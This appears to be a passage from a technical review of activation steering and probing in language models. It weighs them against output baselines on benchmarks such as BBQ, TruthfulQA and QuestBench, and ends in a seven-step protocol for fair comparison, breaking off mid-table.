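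The effect also appears in 288 pairs of QuestBench problems, each with one solvable problem and one that lacks a necessary fact. Qwen3-8B originally gave the solvable problem the higher margin in 92% of the pairs, but it answered No to both problems in 187 of them. After the training, both margins were higher in every pair, and the solvable problem still had the higher margin in 93% to 94% of them. In the 187 pairs where the model had answered No to both problems, it now gave different answers to the two problems in 117 and answered Yes to both in 59.

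### When saying yes more often raises accuracy

If d′ stays constant, the effect of a push depends on where the criterion started. With balanced classes and equal variances,

accuracy = ½ [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)],

which is largest at c = 0. Take d′ = 1.5 and lower c by 0.5. A conservative model that starts at c = +0.4 improves from 75.6% to 77.2%, because it gains more hits than false alarms. A permissive model that starts at −0.4 drops from 75.6% to 69.5%, because it already said yes to most of the cases that deserved it.

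The models trained on steered copies followed this pattern. Balanced accuracy rose by 1.2 to 6.2 points in all 10 combinations where the model started conservative. It fell in 12 of the 13 where the model started permissive, though some of these changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest loss was 9.5 points, for Mistral-24B on When2Tool, which asks whether a question needs a tool. That model already said yes to nearly every question that needed one, so pushing it further toward yes mostly added false alarms.

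A developer also can't measure the criterion on one task and assume it holds on another. Across models, the criterion on the tool questions had almost no correlation with the criterion on three of four outside benchmarks. The developer therefore needs some labelled examples from the new task to decide whether to steer the model toward yes or toward no.

Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on the correct, computed answers to 1,203 tool questions, and accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for imitating a steered copy. The slope a rose by about 0.5 to 1.2 and τ came close to zero, so the labels had improved both the ranking and the threshold. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come from practice with the format. The gain was limited to the tool questions, and the models' sensitivity didn't improve consistently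 on the outside benchmarks.

### A constant set with fifty examples

Always steering towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 model-benchmark pairs. Dong and colleagues then used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the sign and strength of the steering, with the option of not steering. As a control, they used the same rule to choose a constant to add to the log-odds of one answer, without changing the activations.

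| Method | Combinations tested | Accuracy rose | No clear change | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering always towards acting | 25 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Steering set with fifty examples | 25 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Constant set with fifty examples | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The constant applies to only 20 combinations because one benchmark has no answer token. It matched or beat steering in 19 of them. The exception was gemma-2-9b on When2Tool, where steering added 11.3 points and the constant added 7.5. For phi-4 on the same benchmark, the constant added 10.7 points and steering added 8.4.

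We'd expect roughly this result from a direction built to predict a model's own answers. The direction contains no information about which answers are right beyond the fifty labels used to set its strength, and the constant was set using those labels too. A direction trained on correct answers might do more. Park and colleagues used such a direction to edit Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't compare the edit with corrected logits. Dong and colleagues' result is a good reason to run that comparison, but we can't predict the outcome from it.

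Written reasoning can also shift the criterion. Dong and colleagues tested six models with at least 8 billion parameters with and without it. Reasoning moved τ significantly towards acting in three of these models and did not significantly raise sensitivity in any of them. It did raise sensitivity in the four smaller models.

### A fear direction and 65 damaged buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a study of earthquake damage, found a larger shift in criterion and some evidence that steering can do better than a threshold. It used a vision-language model that examines photographs of a building, writes a report and then rates the building as safe, restricted or unsafe. The test set had 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. The model rated only 10 of the 37 as unsafe, but it made no false alarms on the other 28.

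Zhou averaged the model's activations over photographs that evoke fear, subtracted the average for neutral photographs, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it judged the buildings. The photographs had been screened to exclude damaged buildings. With the fear vector added, the model detected 28 of the unsafe buildings and made 10 false alarms. Its criterion moved from +1.354 to −0.161, and d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028. A vector built from happy photographs had almost no effect on detection.

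The fall in d′ is very uncertain. The unsteered model made no false alarms, so its d′ depends on the small correction Zhou added to the counts. If it had made a single false alarm, the same formula would have given a d′ of 1.03, and the apparent loss from steering would have disappeared.

Zhou also lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's own probability of "unsafe" until it flagged 38 buildings, the same number as with steering. This gave a d′ of only 0.529. The ranking of the buildings had not changed, so d′ at a single threshold is a poor measure of discrimination for this model. Comparing the two methods at equal counts is fairer, and steering did better on that comparison. The reported d′ and c imply that steering caught 28 unsafe buildings with 10 false alarms, while the lower threshold caught 25 with 13 false alarms.

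This comparison favours the internal method, but the difference is three buildings in each class and could easily be chance. The fear direction plausibly did more than shift a threshold. Steering only while the model examined the photographs and wrote its report produced 94% of the increase in detection, while steering only the final rating produced 6%. The reports became more severe for 21 buildings and less severe for 15, so steering changed the evidence that the model used for its rating. That could change how the buildings rank against each other, which shifting a threshold can't do.

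### Yes-biases in introspection experiments

Steering that makes a model more likely to say yes to any question can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. To test whether a model can detect changes to its own activations, researchers add a direction for some concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. If the added direction raises the score of "yes" for every question, the model will appear to detect the change even if it can't.

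*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B readier to say yes even to unrelated questions. With strong injections at the earliest layer, the model seemed to detect them 97.3% of the time, even after a correction for its usual preference for NO. But the injections shifted the answer margin toward YES by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model could still tell which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, which a general bias toward yes can't explain.

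*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same model, with the question of whether 1 + 1 = 3 as a control. The paper treats this result as evidence against a yes-bias, but a control score that rises and falls with the detection score suggests that there is one.

Controls with obvious answers can also miss a bias if researchers measure probabilities instead of logits. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections changed the probability of yes by less than 0.2% on questions with obvious answers and by up to 39.1% on questions about introspection. Adding the same amount to the logit difference between yes and no on every question could produce a similar contrast. Adding 2 to a difference of 0 raises the probability of yes from 50% to 88%, but adding 2 to a difference of −9 raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ambiguous questions are a better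 control. The probability of yes changed by at most 8.0% on those, which is evidence against a uniform bias, but it changed by up to 25.8% on questions that the model often gets wrong.

Larger models are less biased towards yes in general, but may still favour it under a particular prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found little general yes-bias in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, though, injections produced as many yes answers when the question was about another model as when it was about the model itself. The yes rate was clearly higher for questions about the model itself only at some layers.

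### Answers without a yes or a no

There is much less evidence for open-ended text, where no single margin decides the answer. A model can agree, hedge, ask a question or refuse in many different words, and steering can also make it decline more often. Even changing the sampling temperature doesn't isolate the criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the temperature over 168,000 trials with three models and found that sensitivity and criterion changed together. One reason is that temperature affects both which answer the model writes and its confidence in that answer.

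Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, face the same problem. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured yes-bias by asking models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Pressure from the user moved this bias towards "no" in 37 of 90 test combinations and towards "yes" in 9. The study's main measure is therefore the verdict as the model restates it in its own words. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction overlapped almost as much with agreement about facts as with sycophantic agreement (a ratio of 0.94). Steering against sycophancy could also make a model less willing to confirm true statements, and a test using only false statements would miss this effect.

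Dong and colleagues tried to separate readiness to act from a preference for the word "Yes". They trained two models, each to imitate a copy of itself with the Yes logits raised by a constant. On yes-or-no benchmarks, imitating this copy moved c at least as far as imitating a steered copy did. Imitating the steered copy moved c further on When2Call, which uses option letters, and on BFCL-miss-func, where the model writes a tool call or declines. The differences were small, between 0.025 and 0.074, and for Qwen3-8B the Yes preference alone produced half to three quarters of the shift. Steering may therefore affect a more general readiness to act, but the free-form evidence comes from two models and one benchmark.

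BFCL-miss-func is also the benchmark with no answer token for the constant to act on. Steering set with fifty examples raised balanced accuracy there by 4.9 points for Mistral-24B and 4.7 for phi-4. We don't know how much of this gain an output method could match. One candidate is a prompt that makes the model more or less willing to call tools. Another is to ask a separate yes-or-no question before each call and fit a threshold to the margin between yes and no.

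## Steering that improves a score by answering less often

Steering can lower a model's measured bias by making it answer fewer questions. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this on BBQ, the social bias test that Park and colleagues also used. In the Religion category, steering cut the share of ambiguous questions a model answered from 84.5% to 48.5%. The bias score improved slightly, although the answers the model still gave were more stereotyped than before. Steering often shifted the criterion for saying yes on yes-or-no questions, but here it shifted the model's readiness to answer at all.

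### How the BBQ score treats "unknown"

Each question in *BBQ* (2021) concerns two people from different social groups. The possible answers are the two people and an "unknown" option, such as "can't be determined". In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't settle the question, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing facts, so the correct answer is one of the two people.

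Let r be the share of ambiguous questions on which the model names a person, and q the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Then

ambiguous score = r × (2q − 1).

The factor 2q − 1 is the signed preference. It is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, 0 if the answers are evenly split, and −1 if every answer goes against the stereotype. BBQ's formula uses the error rate instead of r, but naming a person is always an error here, so the two are equal. The disambiguated score is 2q − 1 alone.

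A model that always chooses "unknown" gets an ambiguous score of 0, which is fair because "unknown" is always the right answer to the ambiguous questions. A lower score can therefore reflect more "unknown" answers rather than a weaker preference for the stereotype. *MASCRDM* (2026) still scales the score by the error rate, but it also reports accuracy on both versions, which would show if a model had stopped answering. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, reports the bias scores alongside F1, a measure of how well the model answers.

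### Religion and socioeconomic status

Li, Song and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, scaled it to length 1, and called it v. They then changed the activations h at one layer to

h − α(h · v)v.

With α = 1, this removes the direction from the activations. Their main experiment used α = 8, which reverses the component along v and makes it seven times as large. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in two of the 11 categories, where SES stands for socioeconomic status:

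| | Religion | SES |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous score | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.373 → 0.020 |
| Share of ambiguous questions answered | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.892 → 0.542 |
| Signed preference among those answers | 0.089 → 0.148 | 0.418 → 0.037 |
| Score if only the answer rate had changed | 0.043 | 0.227 |
| Disambiguated score | 0.017 → 0.075 | 0.065 → 0.019 |

The signed preference is the score divided by the answer rate, and in Religion it rose by two thirds. If the unsteered model had declined questions at random until it answered only 48.5% of them, its score would have been 0.043, better than the score with steering.

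In SES, declining questions at random would have lowered the score to 0.227, which accounts for 41% of the total drop. The rest came from the change in preference. But this split depends on which change we count first. If we count the change in preference first, it accounts for 96% of the drop, because answering less often makes little difference once the preference is near zero.

The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. The disambiguated score fell in 8, and its average across all 11 fell by 0.020. The disambiguated scores started close to zero, and several fell below it, which means a preference against the stereotype. Only four moved closer to zero.

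The lower answer rate seems to explain only part of the apparent improvement, although Li, Song and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to it. In their table, dividing each ambiguous score by its answer rate shows that the preference among answered questions fell in every category except Religion. If the model had declined questions at random to match the steered model's answer rates, the mean score would have fallen from 0.177 to 0.135. Steering lowered it to 0.034, so about 70% of the reduction remains after accounting for the lower answer rates.

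The remaining effect may not be a reduction in bias, because a model that no longer follows the question and names either person at random also has a signed preference of zero. The same dose lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 54.5% to 31.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 11.6 to 57.4.

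The steered model also declined questions it should have answered. In a sample of six categories, steering switched 23.1% of answers to ambiguous questions to "unknown", and 20.8% of answers to disambiguated questions, where "unknown" is wrong. Religion accounted for 208 of the 312 wrong switches, and after steering the model answered 8.4% of the disambiguated religion questions correctly.

The size of the effect depends on how the experimenter determines the model's answer. Li, Song and colleagues treated the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability as the model's answer. On one sample of 600 questions, steering raised the share of "unknown" answers by 20.2 percentage points under this rule, but by only 2.1 points when they summed the log-probabilities rather than averaging them.

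### How common the problem is

To see how often answering less explains an improvement, the team examined 99 combinations of settings such as the layer and the steering strength. They split the change in the share of all questions that got a stereotyped answer, r × q, into two parts:

- answer-rate part = (r₁ − r₀) × q₀
- preference part = r₁ × (q₁ − q₀)

where 0 stands for the unsteered model and 1 for the steered one. The answer-rate part made up more than half of the total change in 17% of the combinations. In 11% it exceeded the whole change, so the preference had moved the wrong way. But the median was only 4%, so the Qwen2.5-7B experiment is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

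These shares describe r × q, which can disagree with the BBQ score. In the Age category, the score and the answer rate imply that 66% of the ambiguous questions got a biased answer before steering, but the reported stereotype rate is 52%. A likely reason is that BBQ asks about good traits as well as bad ones. When the question is who probably has an okay memory, the paper labels "my grandma" as the stereotyped option, although a biased model would name the younger person. Among answered Age questions, the two measures even moved in opposite directions, as steering reduced the BBQ score's signed preference from 0.351 to 0.155 but raised the share of stereotyped answers from 53% to 61%. The figures of 17% and 11% are therefore rough.

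### Changing the preference without changing the answer rate

Steering can change a score without making the model answer much less often, as results from Llama-3.2-3B show. The share of "unknown" answers rose by less than three percentage points in five of the six categories tested, yet the disambiguated score fell in all six. In five of the six, it fell so far below zero that the model ended up further from neutral than before; in one category, it went from 0.083 to −0.381. Weaker steering might have left the scores closer to zero.

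Li, Song and colleagues say that Llama's score on ambiguous questions didn't change because its answer rate didn't change. But by their formula, a weaker preference on those questions would still have lowered the score. The preference probably changed only on the disambiguated questions, or only on the measure that ignores whether a trait is good or bad.

On the Age category, a one-line prompt did better than any steering direction in the comparison. It reduced the stereotype rate by 11.3 percentage points, of which 4.6 came from a change in preference. The best steering direction achieved a 2.6-point reduction from preference. The prompt's other 6.7 points came from answering less often, as the answer rate fell from about 99% to 86%. This comparison covers one model and one category, and it uses the doubtful stereotype measure.

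StereoSet is a bias test whose third option is an unrelated sentence instead of "unknown", so a model can't improve its score by declining to answer. On this test, steering hardly changed how often four models chose one of the two relevant sentences, and it had no consistent effect on which of the two they preferred.

Internal access may still help if researchers choose the direction differently. The team's alternative, GCD, uses gradients, which measure how small changes in the activations affect each option's score. It takes the direction that most changes the balance between the two people and removes the part that would change the score of "unknown". On new question templates, it changed Qwen2.5-7B's share of "unknown" answers by only −0.5 points, compared with +7.1 for the original direction. The part of the change due to preference was four times as large (−1.6 points against −0.4),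 and perplexity rose only to 12.8. GCD worked about as well without the "unknown" constraint, so the benefit seems to come from using gradients. On Llama-3.2-3B, which had no answer-rate problem, GCD made the preference worse.

### "I have no comment" on TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and it counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always answers "No comment" therefore gets a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues pointed this out and added a second measure, informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

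GPT-3's best prompt told it to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With that prompt, it was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Different prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness significantly but not the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

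Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output of those heads in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. In their main demonstration, truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 54.5% and informativeness fell from 96.7% to 93.3%.

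Abstention explains little of that gain. If all the uninformative answers were truthful, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 28.3% to 47.8%, which accounts for 19.5 of the 22.9 points, or 85%. Informativeness fell more for Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Its truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its informativeness, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering also produced more answers of "I have no comment".

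Some of the answers newly scored as truthful avoided the question in other ways. One question asked for the surname of an actress called Jennifer, and the right answer was Love Hewitt. The original model said "Jennifer Lopez" and the steered model said just "Jennifer", which counted as an improvement. When the model had to choose from a list of answers, its accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%, so steering improved its ranking of true and false answers much less than it improved its written answers.

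Li, Patel and colleagues' main score multiplies the percentage of answers that are truthful by the percentage that are informative, which limits the reward for abstaining but doesn't remove it. A model that gives false answers to half of the questions and "no comment" to the other half is 50% truthful and 50% informative, so it scores 25% even though none of its answers is both. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scoring each answer on both measures before averaging.

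An output method did better with the same labels. Using 5% of the questions, Li, Patel and colleagues compared steering with a prompt that contained solved examples:

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Both | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering and prompting made the model about equally truthful, but only steering made it less informative. Adding steering to the prompt raised the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores by 1.9 points, compared with 13 points when the baseline was the unchanged model.

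The paper also reports that its probes were 40 points more accurate than the model's written answers, and presents this gap as a sign that the model knows more than it says. The two accuracies aren't on the same scale, because the probes classified supplied answers as true or false, where guessing gives 50%, while the model had to write its own answers to questions designed to mislead it.

### What later studies of truthfulness found

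Later work confirmed that steering can reduce informativeness. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that steering more heads, or steering them more strongly, made LLaMA-2-7B-chat's answers less informative. *IDEEA* (2026) uses the product of truthfulness and informativeness as its headline score because a model can raise its truthfulness score by answering "I don't know".

The choice of judge also affects these scores. *REAL* (2025) tested Inference-Time Intervention with gpt-5-mini as the judge. In one setting, 54.6% of the answers were truthful and only 6.2% were informative. In another, the figures were 57.5% and 25.8%. Li, Patel and colleagues had reported almost the same truthfulness with 93.3% informativeness. Some of the difference in informativeness may come from a stricter judge instead of from steering, so it's safer to compare steered and unsteered models under the same judge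 than to compare scores across papers.

Steering can also raise truthfulness without making answers much less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adjusts the steering using a linear model of how activations change from layer to layer. On Llama-3-8B, this improved the product of truthfulness and informativeness by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%. ActAdd, a simpler method, improved the product by 13% but made the answers noticeably less informative.

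### Steering towards "I don't know"

Some researchers deliberately steer a model towards abstention, hoping it will decline only the questions it can't answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a direction that distinguishes questions that can be answered using a given text from those that can't. At full strength, steering along it made models abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) applied an abstention direction to casual conversation, where it raised the share of withheld responses from 8–14% to 64–90%. A steered Llama model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying there was no prior conversation or context.

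Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, got more selective results with weak steering. They gave 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset to LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, each model gave its most likely answer and five random samples. If none of the six was correct, they classed a wrong most likely answer as uncertain when at most two samples repeated it and confident when at least four did.

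Steering turned 18% to 44% of the uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of the confident ones. It also made the models abstain on 1% to 7% of the questions they had answered correctly. Steering along a random direction with the same side effects on ordinary text turned only 1% to 9% of the uncertain errors into abstentions, so the chosen direction did more than disturb the model.

A rule based on outputs might do as well. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They set a threshold that about 10% of correct answers exceeded. For LLaMA, it flagged 78% of the uncertain errors and 22% of the confident ones. Replacing every flagged answer with "I don't know" would have removed many more errors than steering did (44% and 5%), but also somewhat more correct answers (about 10% against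 7%). Entropy has an advantage in this comparison, because errors that vary between samples are likely to have high entropy.

### Whether abstentions count in a probe comparison

Abstentions can also decide whether a probe appears to beat an output baseline. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, whether any of its six answers would be correct. They compared its AUROC with that of first-token entropy:

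| Comparison | Probe against entropy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers only: was any sample correct? | Probe ahead by 0.13 for LLaMA and 0.17 for Gemma, not ahead for Qwen |
| The same, with abstentions included | Probe ahead for all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Uncertain or confident error? | Entropy higher for all three models, significantly for LLaMA and Gemma |

The probe leads on all three models when abstentions count, but it has no lead on Qwen when they don't. Entropy wins the last comparison, but this doesn't reverse the earlier result because the task there is to tell two kinds of error apart, with no correct samples.

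The effect of abstentions comes from which cases the test includes, not from calibration. The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, and abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the probe's training cases that lacked a correct answer, so the probe mostly learned to predict when a model would say "I don't know".

First-token entropy is poorly suited to that task. When a model is almost certain to abstain, it puts nearly all its probability on the first word of "I don't know", so its entropy is as low as when it is confident in a factual answer. With abstentions included, entropy scored close to or below chance for LLaMA and Gemma. The probability of starting an abstention is also a model output, and it would separate these two cases. Combining it with entropy might close much of the gap with the probe, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't test such a baseline.

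## How to compare an internal method with an output baseline

Many of the studies above left out an output baseline that would have taken little work to add. A fair comparison takes seven steps, most of which use scores that the experimenter already has. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) followed most of these steps in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, differing only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used algebra software to check that the answer stayed the same. A problem counted as sensitive if the detail lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, which means dividing its probability by about 1.65 or more. They then tested whether a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could predict, before the model answered, which problems were sensitive.

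### 1. State the claim

A probe can beat an output baseline by ranking cases better, giving better probabilities, or leading to better decisions at one operating point, such as a 5% review budget. Researchers who choose among these claims after seeing the results can often find one that favours the probe. They can prevent this by writing down the claim, the metric and the operating point before opening the test set. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar fixed their 0.5 cut-off on a pilot of 30 problems before they trained any probe.

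Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to send each of 3,957 safety-related questions to a person or a model, whichever was more likely to be right. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the model alone to 78.0%. They tested several confidence scores and calibration methods in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration on the test data, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

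### 2. Use the strongest output score available

A probe looks better when the baseline is weak. In the physics study, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760. A language model prompted to judge the problems scored 0.480, a classifier that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.599, and a classifier based on the model's next-token entropy scored 0.727. The probe's lead is therefore 0.280, 0.161 or 0.033, depending on the baseline. Mishra and colleagues describe the probe and the entropy classifier as on par.

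The strongest output score sometimes beats the internal method. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence based on token probabilities detected errors better than a probe in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B, the difference in AUROC was 0.157. The comparison favored the probe, because it used the best of five token positions. However, the probe could flag an error before the model wrote anything.

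The score should be continuous. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about another model's activations. When asked to rate their confidence on a five-label scale, they favoured "very high" almost every time. But the probabilities they gave to the five labels still ranked right answers above wrong ones, and did so better than a written confidence number on all four models tested.

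For most tasks, the comparison needs only one extra pass per case to record the model's probability of answering yes. If the model can decline to answer, the baseline should also include its probability of declining.

### 3. Give both methods the same labels

The baseline should learn from the same labelled examples as the probe, because otherwise the probe's lead may come from the labels. The experimenter should use them to fit three corrections of increasing flexibility:

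- a threshold, which alone removed 31 of the 39.8 points in the logic experiment
- a constant for each answer option (three constants for four options, because adding the same number to every logit changes nothing)
- an increasing curve, from Platt scaling or isotonic regression

Fitting a calibration curve takes seconds, and the fit should also use the labels to choose whether the curve rises or falls. In pilot work for *Represented but misread*, GPT-5.4-mini rated its confidence that German chat messages were AI-written, with AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34. A falling curve would turn the AUC of 0.20 into 0.80. A paper should report any such reversal, because the direction might be different on other data.

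These corrections use the labels only to adjust a single score. A stronger baseline trains a classifier on several output scores and on visible features of the answer, such as its length. If the probe also beats this baseline, its lead is much harder to attribute to its training on labels.

### 4. Report ranking, probabilities and decisions together

ECE is a poor basis for choosing between methods once both have been calibrated on labeled data. In the activation-oracle study, calibrators fitted on half of the data gave nearly every method a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The methods still differed in AUROC. The Brier score and its components reflect improvements in both calibration and discrimination, and recall at the intended budget measures the practical benefit to a user.

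Suppose a model gives 1,000 test answers, of which 700 are right. Each score below sorts the answers into four groups. Each cell gives the predicted probability that an answer is right, then the share that were right. All fitted values come from separate training data, so they differ slightly from the test results.

| Answers in group | Yes-probability, raw | Yes-probability, recalibrated | Trained output classifier | Probe |
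|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 (30%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.20 (25%) | 0.10 (20%) |
| 200 | 0.80 (50%) | 0.45 (50%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.40 (40%) |
| 300 | 0.90 (70%) | 0.70 (70%) | 0.75 (73%) | 0.75 (76%) |
| 400 | 1.00 (90%) | 0.90 (90%) | 0.90 (91.5%) | 0.95 (93%) |

These invented results give the following report:

| | Yes-probability, raw | Yes-probability, recalibrated | Trained output classifier | Probe |
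|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.820 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.146 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| Right decisions with a cut-off of ½ | 70% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| Wrong answers caught at 10% review | 70 of 300 | 70 of 300 | 75 of 300 | 80 of 300 |

The uncertainty term is 0.210 for every method, so each Brier score is 0.210 plus the miscalibration minus the resolution. Recalibrating the yes-probability reduces the probe's gain to 37% of its original size in Brier score and 60% in accuracy, but doesn't change its gain in AUROC. Against the trained output classifier, the probe's gain is 20% of the original in Brier score, 30% in accuracy and 50% in AUROC. At a 10% budget, the probe catches five more errors than that classifier, and no method could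 catch more than 100.

### 5. Add controls to steering experiments

Steering may only make a model more likely to say yes or less likely to answer. To check for this, a paper should report d′ and c for yes-or-no questions, with the AUROC of the margin where possible, and the answer rate for models that may decline. It should also include three controls on the same questions. The first adds a constant to one answer's logit, which usually did as well as steering in Dong and colleagues' comparisons. The second uses a prompt to ask for the desired behaviour, and the third steers in a random direction. Each control takes one more run, plus a few to tune its strength on the same labelled examples used to tune the steering.

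A random direction can change a model's activations too little to serve as a control. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, a random direction left the share of stereotyped answers unchanged to three decimal places. But the paper's method subtracts eight times the activation's component along the direction. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so for a random direction this typically changes an activation by 8/√3584, or 13% of its length. The change is much larger for a direction along which the activations have a large component.

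It's better to use a random direction that disturbs the answers as much as the chosen one. Dong and colleagues also did this, by strengthening a random direction until the disturbances matched. The random direction then either left the criterion unchanged or made the model give the same answer to everything, which is good evidence that their chosen direction did something specific. *Beyond Bias Scores* adds a useful check by running the steering code with its strength set to zero, which would reveal changes caused by the code itself.

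### 6. Choose layers on training data and keep related cases together

Choosing the best layer on the test data tends to overstate its AUROC. If 30 layers are equally good and their measured AUROCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest will be about 0.04 too high on average. Real layers make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer inside each training fold, which selected layer 18 all 30 times and changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar seem to have reported the best of 28 layers on the test data, so part of their probe's 0.033 lead could be luck.

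All versions of a question should stay on the same side of every split, or the probe can succeed by recognising the question. They should also stay together when the experimenter estimates uncertainty, usually with a paired bootstrap. This means drawing questions at random with replacement, including every version of each question drawn, scoring both methods on the same draw, and repeating this a few thousand times to see how much the difference in scores varies.

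In the invented example, suppose the probe and the trained output classifier disagree on 130 answers, and the probe is right on 80 of them. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's 3-point lead is 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the answers are instead ten to each of 100 questions, and the differences within a question have a correlation of 0.3, the interval is −1.3 to 7.3 points, which includes zero, so the table would no longer show that the probe is better.

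### 7. Test on new data with the threshold frozen

Thresholds often fail on new data, as they did for several of the detectors above. A minimal test measures accuracy on one new dataset, first with the old threshold and then with a refitted one. Any accuracy that refitting recovers was lost because of the threshold, while a drop in AUROC shows how much worse the ranking became. Both methods need this test, because the one that performs better on the original data may transfer less well. The probe that Gulati and Wunder moved between two mathematics datasets ranked answers worse each time, while their detector based on seven surface features lost at most 0.030 in AUROC.

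The new data may also be easier to rank for reasons unrelated to the probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar applied a frozen probe to 15 new physics problems and got an AUROC of 0.820, higher than on the original problems. Within each type of irrelevant detail, the AUROC was only 0.667 to 0.688. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the types apart, so it's worth reporting the AUROC within each type as well.

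### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

A probe can beat every output baseline and still show little about the model, because the wording of the input may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs O predicts the target T, and the ceiling is how well the full input I can predict it. For a numerical target, both are shares of variance explained (R²):

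floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe with an R² of 0.6 recovers 25% of the headroom if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but 83% if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7. Garg estimates the floor from the simple inputs and the ceiling from the full input, training the same kinds of predictor on each as on the activations and scoring them all on held-out data.

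Garg first tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies. The models received each study's result and sampling variance, but had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight the studies should receive. When Garg changed the data so that sampling noise dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it.

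Garg then re-examined four published claims about language models and a model trained on the board game Othello. The floors for the language models used only short sequences of letters or words from the input. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs, and the floor knew who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. The scores are R² for places and accuracy for the rest:

| Claim | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
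|---|---|---|---|
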